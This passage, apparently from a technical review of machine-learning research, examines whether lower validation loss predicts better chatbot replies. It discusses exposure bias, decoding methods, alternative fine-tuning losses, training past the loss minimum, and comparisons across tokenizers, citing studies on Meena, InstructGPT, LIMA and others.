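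These examples prove that the two measures can diverge, but not how often. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 study in which image models with better likelihoods also tended to be better at fooling people. They caution that the study used small image patches and that all its models had been trained to minimise the same divergence, so the correlation might not hold for models trained differently. Checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run have a lot in common, which makes extreme divergence less likely, but a 1% failure could still appear in one checkpoint and not in the next.

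### Mistakes that the loss never shows the model

Suppose a chatbot has just written that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One model might correct itself in the next sentence, while another might go on to describe Sydney's role as the seat of government. Ordinary validation loss is unlikely to reveal this difference unless some references contain similar mistakes, because teacher forcing puts the reference's "Canberra" in the context whatever the model would have generated. Researchers call the gap this creates between training and use "exposure bias".

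*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a simple argument, which it attributes to Yann LeCun, that the problem should be severe. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the argument goes, a reply of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 500 tokens, that is less than 1%. The paper objects that the errors are not independent. A model can attend to everything it has already written, and there is some evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. The paper also argues that only a small share of tokens are decisive. If ten tokens out of 500 determine whether the reply is correct, the same 1% error rate leaves it correct about 90% of the time.

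Researchers can measure exposure bias directly when they train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *DistillLens* (2026) uses a metric from Arora and colleagues that compares the student's errors in two conditions:

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

R(l) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over l tokens when it continues its own text. The other term, ε(l), is its average divergence per token when it continues the teacher's text. If the student diverges by 0.02 per token when it continues the teacher's text, the expected total over 100 tokens is 2. If the total is 3 when it continues its own text, the excess error is 50%.

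*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that handles both images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with replies of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the two conditions widened as the replies got longer. This is good evidence that exposure bias exists, but both comparisons use a larger model's probabilities as the standard, and a student model can diverge from its teacher without writing anything a reader would object to.

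The evidence on how much exposure bias matters for text is mixed. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable drop in quality when its audio model had to continue from its own output, but notes that experiments on text models suggest the effect may be minor for them. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which Wang and Sennrich linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, while Schmidt questioned how large the bias is in open-ended generation.

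*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) goes much further, arguing that under ordinary fine-tuning "the model never learns to recover from failure". That seems too strong as a general claim, because some reference replies, particularly those with long reasoning, include a false start and a correction, and a model can learn from those.

Researchers also use exposure bias to explain results without testing for it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that accuracy on maths and programming problems kept improving until about the fifth epoch, and they suggest exposure bias as the likely reason some overfitting helps. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare the model's errors with and without its own text in the context, and the unnecessary caution described above could also explain the pattern.

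Teacher forcing can also make a task look easier than it is. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan called the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic by watching its questioner. Suppose a model has to give a ten-step path to a goal. Five corridors lead from the start and none of them branches, so only the first step requires planning. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct first step before it predicts the other nine, which it can do by following the corridor. A model that guesses the first step at random has a loss of ln 5 on that token and almost nothing on the others, for an average of 0.16. Its perplexity is only 1.17, but it chooses the wrong corridor 80% of the time.

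A chat reply can have the same structure if its opening sentence commits to a diagnosis or recommendation and the rest follows from it. But none of these studies asked people to rate chat replies, so although exposure bias is a plausible cause of bad replies, it is uncertain how much it matters in ordinary conversation.

### Decoding changes the reply and leaves the loss alone

The decoding procedure can matter more than a large difference in loss. Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook (2020) showed this with a 2.7-billion-parameter model in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They used beam search, which keeps several unfinished replies at once, extends each with possible next tokens and retains the most probable results. Beam search tends to favour short replies, so they tried blocking the end-of-reply token until the reply reached a minimum length.

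They had the model talk to itself with and without the minimum, then showed people pairs of conversations and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Each comparison had about 140 judgements.

| Minimum length in tokens | Preferred the version with a minimum | Preferred the version without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 40 | 82% | 18% |

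Every row used the same weights and therefore had the same validation loss. An 83–17 result corresponds to a lead of about 275 Elo points.

The advantage also appeared in conversations with people. The model tied 50–50 with Google's chatbot Meena on the same question when it had no minimum length, and won 75–25 with a minimum of 20 tokens.

Raters often favour longer text, which may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because raising the minimum from 20 tokens to 40 brought no further gain. The average reply had grown from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens, close to the 18.0 that people used with each other. People who talked to the version with longer replies also wrote more, 16.3 tokens per message instead of 11.3, which suggests they were more interested in the conversation.

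A decoder can affect how checkpoints compare even when a developer uses the same one for all of them. Roller and colleagues also built a "retrieve and refine" model, which looks up an existing reply and uses it as raw material for a new one. Its average perplexity was slightly worse than that of its base model (14.2 against 13.8), but with standard beam search, people found it significantly more engaging. When both models had a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, the difference was no longer significant. The retrieved replies had probably compensated for dull decoding, and that advantage shrank once the decoder improved.

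In the same study, a 9.4-billion-parameter version had a lower loss than the 2.7-billion-parameter one, with an average perplexity of 8.6 against 9.0, but people preferred the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons. The margin was narrow, and the two models did about equally well when people judged which chatbot sounded more human. Roller and colleagues couldn't explain the result.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), who developed Meena, had already noticed how much decoding matters. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they gave the model the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Of the ten replies that beam search found, the most probable was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the others were minor variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." When they sampled replies instead, the sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, huge waves, the smell of the sea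 and a degree in marine biology. These replies had much lower log-likelihood scores but made much better conversation.

For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues used a compromise called sample-and-rank, which samples several replies and keeps the most probable. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. Choosing from 20 samples instead of taking the first one raised this average by about 10 points. Choosing from 400 pushed further towards high probability and made the replies less sensible. Later, changing the sampling settings and adding a rule against repetition raised the average from 72% to 79% without further training.

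Beam search can still be a reasonable choice, despite the ocean example. In Roller and colleagues' tests, beam search with a minimum length did about as well as sampling, which suggests that the short replies were a large part of the problem. The best choice also depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues got their best summaries at a temperature of zero, which would be a poor setting for a chatbot meant to entertain.

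In *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023) studied more systematically whether people like probable replies. They used several decoders to generate replies from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model and had people rate how relevant and interesting the replies were, and how well they kept the conversation going. Overall, the ratings did not correlate with the average log-probability of a reply's tokens. The study used only one small model from 2019, so the result may not apply to current chatbots, but it fits the pattern in Meena's replies.

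### Whether log-likelihood is the right objective after pretraining

Several research groups have recently asked whether developers should fine-tune on log-likelihood at all. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that includes it. If p is the probability of the reference token, the loss on that token is

$$f^{\alpha}(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

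As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual −log p. When α is 1, it becomes 1 − p, so minimizing it maximizes the average probability of the reference tokens.

The losses weight tokens differently. The training signal for the reference token is proportional to p^α(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. In the example of the name and date, ordinary log-likelihood (α = 0) gives each determined token a weight of 0.30 and the free word choice a weight of 0.80, so the word that matters least gets the most weight. With the plain-probability loss (α = 1), the weights are 0.21 and 0.16. If the free word's probability is only 0.002, its weight is almost 1 under log-likelihood and 0.002 under plain probability.

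On maths problems, where the pretrained models already predicted the reference solutions fairly well, the plain-probability loss did much better. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 22.7% to 36.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6.5% to 10.6%. Keeping the log-likelihood loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well, raising the Qwen model's accuracy to 38.2%. This is good evidence that training on the unlikely tokens was hurting accuracy.

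But an unlikely token can also be what the model needs to learn. Li and colleagues also trained models on puzzles about words drawn in text characters, where reference tokens had an average probability of about 0.01 before training. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with log-likelihood. It solved none after training with plain probability, because that loss gives almost no weight to tokens the model doesn't already expect. On medical questions, which fell between the two extremes, the losses performed about equally well.

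In the experiment closest to ordinary chat, the researchers fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on general instruction data and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge chooses between replies. The judge favoured replies from log-likelihood training for the smallest model and from plain-probability training for the largest. If human raters agree, the case for log-likelihood training may weaken as pretrained models improve.

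The plain-probability alternative has already spread. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls it "recently popularized" and uses it alongside log-likelihood. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) tries to get the advantages of both losses. It argues that no fixed weighting can both teach a model unfamiliar material and sharpen what it already knows, so its method adjusts the weights during training according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. It reports better overall results in all three settings it tested.

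*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) changes the target instead. It trains the model towards a mixture of the reference token and a second distribution over tokens:

$$Q_t = \gamma_t\,\delta_{y_t} + (1 - \gamma_t)\,\tilde{\pi}_t$$

The first term puts all its probability on the reference token, and γ determines how strictly the model must imitate that token. With γ = 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a smaller γ, the second distribution can assign some probability to a synonym that the reference writer did not use.

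Dhanakshirur and colleagues keep log-likelihood but add a penalty for spreading probability over many tokens. The penalty is meant to stop the model from giving probability to answers that no demonstration supports, and in their experiments it consistently improved accuracy on maths and programming problems. It may also make replies less varied, which hardly matters for a maths problem but could matter in conversation.

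These training methods also affect how to choose a checkpoint. A developer who trains with plain probability and then selects the checkpoint with the lowest ordinary validation loss could discard the improvement. In the table of cautious and sharpened models, the sharpened model has a higher loss but also a higher average probability per reference token, 0.81 against 0.65. Li and colleagues found that average probability was higher for the more accurate model on both the maths problems and the word puzzles. However, they measured it on the training data and graded the answers against answer keys, so average probability still needs to be tested against human preferences on held-out chats.

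## Experiments that train past the lowest validation loss

When a model trains on the same examples several times, its validation loss usually falls at first and then rises. The standard advice is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss, a practice called early stopping. A rising loss is thought to mean that the model has begun to memorise its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. In most of the experiments that follow, training past the minimum did not make the replies worse, at least on the kind of task in the training data.

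### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

In the best-known case, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further training still improved both reward model scores and human labellers' ratings.

They therefore chose their final SFT model by its reward score on validation prompts. The reward model was trained on judgments from the same group of contractors who later judged the finished models. In a test that left some contractors out of the training data, it predicted those contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

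Among the experiments in this section, only InstructGPT reports human preference ratings across epochs. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result in one sentence, which gives the direction of the change but not whether the ratings peaked at epoch 3 or epoch 16, or whether people preferred the later checkpoints 52% of the time or 70%. The result also comes from a 2020 base model trained on human-written replies. It is good evidence that the lowest loss and the best human ratings can come at different points in training, but developers today can't use it to decide how long to train.

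The learning rate is another complication. Ouyang and colleagues lowered it gradually over 16 epochs, so a checkpoint saved after the first epoch had trained almost entirely at high rates. A developer who planned to stop after one epoch would have lowered the rate much sooner and ended up with a different model.

### LIMA and OpenAssistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples for 15 epochs. They tracked its perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its replies from 1 to 6. Both perplexity and the grades rose as training went on. They saw similar trends with 7- and 30-billion-parameter models and with other mixtures of training data.

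Part of the rise in perplexity may come from the choice of held-out data. Only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange. The others included wikiHow articles, short stories and 200 replies that the researchers wrote in the voice of a helpful assistant. A model that picked up this voice could become worse at predicting forum answers without memorising anything.

A model could also learn to get better grades through formatting, without giving better advice. ChatGPT's grading instructions described a reply that earns the highest grade as easy to follow because it uses "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists".

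Zhou and colleagues had no automatic measure they trusted, so they chose a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. The prompts had no reference replies from which to compute a loss. By the earlier formula, 50 comparisons reliably reveal a difference only if one checkpoint wins about 70% of the time. Reading 50 replies was probably enough to avoid a bad checkpoint, but not to find the best one. People compared the finished model with other chatbots, but not with its earlier checkpoints.

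OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, had similar doubts about loss. In *Report (draft)*, a training log from 2023, the team writes that its own ratings of sampled replies led it to distrust token accuracy, the share of reference tokens that a model predicts correctly. The log gives no figures for those ratings. The team used two reward models instead and calculated how well each measure agreed with the others.

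The study used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. They range from +1, when two measures rank the models in the same order, to −1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If models with lower loss gave better replies, loss and reward would have a strong negative correlation.

| | Loss | Token accuracy | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | −0.95 | | |
| Larger reward model (6.9 billion parameters) | +0.62 | −0.50 | |
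| Smaller reward model (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.26 | −0.19 | +0.88 |

Both correlations between loss and reward were positive, so the models with higher losses tended to get better reward scores, but the evidence is weak. The log doesn't include the number of models, though every coefficient in the table is possible with a ranking of eight. With eight models, a correlation of 0.62 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance slightly more than 10% of the time.

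The comparison also didn't test longer training. The project fine-tuned both Pythia and LLaMA models, which have different tokenizers, so their losses per token may not be comparable. The draft doesn't describe the reward models' training data and has only the note "fill in later" in its place. These correlations don't support choosing a model by its loss, but they are far too weak to show that a higher loss is better.

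### Eight epochs on customer data

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a much more systematic test at Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. They used data from four customers' tasks, labelled security, leasing, support and docs, with 5,000 training examples each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on every task, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and added a smaller Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

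Separate runs trained each model for one, two, four or eight epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. This removes the complication in the InstructGPT result, because the one-epoch model is what a developer would get by planning for one epoch.

For both 8-billion-parameter models, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs on every task, with either training method, and then rose steadily until the eighth. On the harder tasks it rose by 40% to 120%. A minimum loss of 0.50, for example, would rise to between 0.70 and 1.10, and perplexity from 1.6 to between 2.0 and 3.0. The smaller model's loss rose faster.

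O'Neill and colleagues then had each model write replies to 200 test prompts per task, and GPT-5.5 graded them by criteria developed with the customer. The main criterion was whether the reply followed instructions for the support task, and whether it avoided critical errors for the leasing task. As the loss rose, the grades stayed about the same or improved through eight epochs, so stopping at the lowest loss would not have improved performance on the task and might have reduced it.

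It is less clear whether the extra training helped. O'Neill and colleagues write that the task score "holds or rises" up to eight epochs, but also that it "does not improve" past about two. These statements are compatible if most changes were small. With 200 prompts, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gain of a few points. A large decline in quality would have been easier to see, but none appeared.

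The way Baseten produced the training data probably made long training look safer than it usually is. A model drafted each reply, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. GPT-5.5 later judged the fine-tuned models by the same criteria, so a model that imitates the data very closely should do well on the test, even if it has memorised a lot. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not independent of the training data. An ordinary chat dataset contains some mediocre reference replies, and training on those for eight passes could do more harm.

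They also tested whether a larger dataset would make longer training worthwhile, at least as measured by loss. Making the same number of repeated passes through 10,000 examples instead of 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. But even with 15,000 examples, four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs. Task scores from these runs sometimes peaked at four epochs, but each score was based on only 50 prompts, so they are too noisy to show whether longer training helped.

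Loss was a better guide to other decisions in the same study, such as the learning rate and batch size, so its failure here may be specific to repeated passes through the same data.

### Agents with checkable answers

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of AI agents by researchers at Stanford and New York University, shows an especially clear gap between the lowest loss and the best performance. An agent is a model that takes actions over several steps. In this study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model could search Wikipedia up to four times before answering, and a program checked the answer.

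The model learned by imitating a much larger Qwen3 model. The researchers collected one to four demonstrations for each of 1,000 questions and trained for three, five or seven epochs. They measured validation loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other questions and accuracy on 3,000 further questions.

In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch had the lowest loss. In all 11, the most accurate checkpoint came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. The table shows the runs that lasted seven epochs.

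| Demonstrations per question | Accuracy after epoch 1 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 7 | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.1% (epoch 6) |
| 2 | 48.0% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% (epoch 4) |
| 3 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.6% | 52.6% (epoch 7) |
| 4 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% (epoch 7) |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came by the third epoch. After that, accuracy mostly stayed level, even though the validation loss continued to rise with every epoch. The loss rose in steps at the boundaries between epochs, as one would expect if the model was memorising demonstrations and then training on them again.

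The reported accuracy gap between the best checkpoint and the one with the lowest validation loss is somewhat too large, because the researchers used the same 3,000 questions to find the best checkpoint and to measure its advantage. Each accuracy figure has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.8 points, so chance probably raised the highest score a little. Comparing the first checkpoint with the last avoids this problem, since neither was selected for its score. In all 12 runs that used only full demonstrations, the last checkpoint was more accurate than the first, by 1.6 to 6.6 points.

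The researchers also trained agents for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and saved a checkpoint every half epoch. In all 15 runs, the most successful checkpoint came between the fifth and eighth epochs of an eight-epoch schedule. This fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy on maths and programming problems kept improving until about the fifth epoch.

Some of the late improvement on HotpotQA may come from greater confidence, which can improve sampled answers even as it raises the loss. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and an agent takes several steps, so one unlikely token can make the attempt fail.

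### Loss compared with keeping the last checkpoint

The maths experiments by Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes this advantage of confidence. Choosing by loss still did worse than keeping the last checkpoint, but by less than in the HotpotQA results. Across their main set of 75 training runs, which covered maths and common-sense questions, the lowest-loss checkpoint was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). Decoding may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but their models, tasks and training lengths also differed.

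Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints by loss, by the correctness of generated answers, and by a method they call checkpoint agreement, which needs no answer key. It finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints in a run, then selects the checkpoint that gives those answers most often.

The table compares the checkpoint each method chose with the last checkpoint on separate test questions. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

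| Method | Maths, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 new runs | School maths with more validation data, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
| Most accurate answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

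The common-sense experiment is the most convincing because Chang and colleagues fixed their procedure before training the models. In that experiment, both methods that used generated answers did about one percentage point better than choosing by validation loss. In the school maths experiment, the intervals are too wide to tell whether choosing by loss helped or hurt.

Neither of the better methods clearly beat the last checkpoint in any column. In the 60 maths runs, which covered 19 combinations of model and training settings, choosing by accuracy did better than the last checkpoint for 9 combinations and worse for 10. The intervals are wide enough to allow small differences, so the methods may not be equally good. But a developer who pays to generate and grade answers from every checkpoint may end up with a model no better than the last one.

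Checkpoints do differ in quality. In a typical run, the best one scored 3.5 points higher than the worst on the test questions. But it is hard to identify the best one from a limited number of questions. Chang and colleagues showed this by splitting the test questions in half and picking the most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of its apparent advantage was luck.

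People who choose a checkpoint by reading replies face the same problem. If they vote on ten checkpoints and the developer keeps the winner, its win rate in that vote will usually be too high. The developer needs to test it on fresh prompts to find out how good it is.

The last checkpoint did well in runs whose length the researchers had set in advance, at 249 to 756 training steps, so these results don't mean that longer training is always better. A developer who trained for ten times as long might find that the last checkpoint was terrible. The results do suggest that once a developer has chosen a sensible training length, an early minimum in validation loss is a poor reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

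### Reasons to take the rise seriously

A model can get better at the task in its training data while getting worse at others. O'Neill and colleagues checked for this with IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B followed 78% of them. After full fine-tuning on the support data, it followed 73% at two epochs and 34% at eight.

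IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the tested combinations. They stayed flat on information-extraction tasks, where they were already low. LoRA lowered scores about as much as full fine-tuning did. With the larger datasets, scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 15 percentage points.

Training on one customer's task also lowered the average score on every other customer's task, by between 5 and 44 points compared with the original model. Even brief fine-tuning on a narrow task causes much of this damage, and O'Neill and colleagues found that just two epochs substantially lowered IFEval scores. But stopping at the lowest loss would have avoided the additional damage from the later epochs.

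This is a serious argument against training a chatbot for long, because users make all kinds of requests. It applies most strongly to narrow training data. A broad chat dataset contains many kinds of instructions, so it might cause less of this damage, although these experiments didn't test one.

However, the validation loss does not measure the damage directly. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs with a constant learning rate and compared it with an eight-epoch run in which the rate declined as usual. The constant-rate model had a slightly lower loss, 0.13 against 0.14, but it followed only 15% of the IFEval instructions, against 39%, and scored lower on the support task. This was a single pair of runs, so it shows only that a model with a lower loss can perform worse on both measures.

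Developers who plan further training have a stronger reason to watch the loss. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on maths problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the correct attempts more likely, so it can only work if at least some attempts are correct.

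More epochs of supervised fine-tuning usually raised accuracy on maths problems, even after the validation loss had started to climb. But models with a higher loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a model trained for eight epochs was more accurate than one trained for two, but visibly worse after both went through reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues then tested how well different measurements, taken before reinforcement learning, predicted the ranking of the models after it.

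| Prediction based on | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual rankings. Validation loss clearly predicted the rankings better than accuracy did, even though accuracy is much closer to what the developers wanted to improve. Predicting the rankings this way could save a lot of money, because each reinforcement-learning run took up to five days.

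Kang and colleagues suggest ruling out models that have both a higher loss and a lower accuracy than an alternative, rather than simply stopping at the lowest loss. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half of the examples worked better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. This conflicts with O'Neill and colleagues' advice to prefer fresh examples over repeated ones, but they based that advice mainly on loss, whereas Kang and colleagues measured maths accuracy.

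The method works only for comparing models trained on the same dataset. Otherwise, a model can have a higher loss just because its training replies were written in a different style from the validation replies. The rewards also came from answer keys, so it is unclear whether a low loss is equally useful before training on human preferences.

The last row of the table suggests why loss might matter for later training. Suppose checkpoint A solves each of ten problems in 20% of its attempts, while checkpoint B solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, B is much better, at 54% against 20%. With 100 attempts per problem, A will almost certainly solve all ten, while B will solve only six. Reinforcement learning can improve A on every problem, but it has no correct attempts to reinforce on the four that B never solves.

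Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. A model with a low validation loss may also have good coverage, because the loss is very high on any reference solution to which the model assigns almost no probability.

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it its previous solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model on all five without checking whether they were correct, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, measured on a held-out tenth of the problems. They used automatic tests to check whether the fine-tuned model's programs worked.

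| Test set | Solved in one attempt, before and after | Solved within 100 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% |

Coverage rose substantially when checkpoints were chosen by loss, but this does not show that loss was the best way to choose them. Fithian and colleagues selected checkpoints in the same way for a control model trained on five independently written solutions, and its coverage changed by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. The varied training solutions therefore explain most of the improvement. Loss was also an unusually suitable measure here because the held-out solutions were varied too, and a model could predict them well only by spreading its probability over different approaches.

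Coverage is useful when a program can test 100 attempts and keep one that works. But a person chatting with a model usually reads one reply, and on single attempts these models got worse on all three test sets.

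## When a lower loss does mean better replies

The strongest evidence from human ratings that lower loss means better replies comes from Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot. Adiwardana and colleagues trained a series of versions and found that people's ratings improved almost linearly as perplexity fell.

### One dataset and one decoder

The versions of Meena differed in number of layers and attention heads, training time, and which of two transformer designs they used. Some learned from the actual next token and others from another model's probabilities. Everything else stayed the same, including the training data of 40 billion words from public social media conversations, the vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, and the decoder, which was sample-and-rank with 20 samples at a temperature of 0.88.

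Crowd workers rated the replies for sensibleness and specificity. In one test, five workers judged each reply to 1,477 fixed conversations of one to three turns. In another, workers had 100 conversations of at least 14 turns with each version, about anything they liked.

On the fixed conversations, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in sensibleness between versions and 94% of the variance in specificity. On the free conversations, it accounted for 93% of the variance in the average of the two ratings, so the result didn't depend on the choice of fixed conversations.

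An R² of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of −0.96. If both measures were normally distributed, the version with the lower perplexity would have the higher rating in about 91% of randomly chosen pairs. Perplexity would be a less reliable guide when two versions have nearly the same perplexity, partly because the ratings are noisy. When the researchers repeated the fixed test seven times with their best version, its average rating had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two versions' average ratings would then have a standard error of nearly 3 points.

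One likely reason for the close agreement is that the ratings covered qualities that ordinary human replies usually have. In free conversation, 97% of people's replies made sense and 75% were specific. A model that predicts such replies well will tend to produce replies with those qualities. The ratings didn't cover humour, empathy, deep reasoning or the ability to answer questions, and the fixed conversations left out simple factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is.

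The researchers also didn't ask anyone to choose between two versions of Meena. Their combined rating did track whether workers found a chatbot's replies "human-like" (R² of 0.96), but people can find a chatbot human-like without wanting to talk to it for long. Roller and colleagues object that the people who talked to Meena knew which chatbot it was, since some opened with "Hi Meena!" This could bias a comparison with rival chatbots, but it wouldn't obviously favour the versions with lower perplexity.

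Meena was trained on conversations from the start, with no separate fine-tuning stage. The result is good evidence that loss can guide decisions about a conversational model's size, design and training length, but only indirect evidence about fine-tuned checkpoints. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lowering perplexity further might raise the best version's rating from 72% to the human level of 86%, but acknowledged that the trend might not continue. Better decoding and a rule against repetition closed half of that gap without changing perplexity.

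### Fine-tuned models that share a recipe

O'Neill and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for supervised fine-tuning, although a language model judged the replies. They used the same two 8-billion-parameter models, four customer tasks and two tuning methods as in their epoch experiments, but trained every model for one epoch. Within each combination they varied only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), which produced 224 models in total. GPT-5.5 again graded the replies to 200 test prompts per task, and the researchers computed the loss on the reference replies to the same prompts.

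For both base models and both tuning methods, models with a lower loss tended to get better grades. The Spearman correlation ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for the same model with LoRA. By the same rough conversion as for Meena, the model with the lower loss would have the better grade in about 63% of pairs at −0.38 and 85% at −0.88.

Some of the correlation probably comes from the difference between bad training runs and good ones. The learning rates varied 33-fold for full fine-tuning and 100-fold for LoRA, so some were far from the best value. A model that has barely learned its task will predict the references badly and write bad replies. On two tasks, leasing and support, the eight fully fine-tuned Qwen3 models had similar losses, and the correlation between loss and grade was close to zero (+0.13). These results support using loss to find a reasonable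 learning rate, but they are weaker evidence for using it to choose between two runs that both went well.

The training data also favoured loss as a measure of quality, because the reference replies had already passed the criteria that GPT-5.5 used for grading. It is unclear whether people would have ranked the 224 models the same way GPT-5.5 did.

Even with this advantage, loss was a poor guide to choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues made 72 comparisons with the same base model, data and batch size, and LoRA never had the lower loss. The gaps were small, and LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. But in their experiments on training length, LoRA's task grades matched or beat those of full fine-tuning, and were clearly higher on leasing.

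### Comparing models from different families

O'Neill and colleagues also graded nine models before any fine-tuning on the customer tasks: six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Within each family, a lower loss went with better grades on every task, though three Llama models are too few to establish much. When the researchers pooled the families, the correlation weakened to −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size but got worse grades.

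Different tokenizers are the most obvious reason to distrust such comparisons. The support replies average 167 tokens for Qwen3 and 129 for Llama. If two models gave a reply the same total probability, the one that divided it into fewer tokens would have a higher loss per token. Bits per byte avoids this because the length of the text in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

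The table applies this to a hypothetical support reply of 600 bytes, or about 600 English characters. The token counts are the real averages, and the losses are invented.

| | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the reply | 167 | 129 |
| Loss per token | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Total loss in nats | 50.1 | 46.4 |
| Bits per byte | 0.120 | 0.112 |

Llama looks 20% worse by loss per token but is about 7% better by bits per byte. A fixed conversion factor would not correct this, because the difference between tokenizers depends on the text. The replies in the security task average 998 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,003 for Llama.

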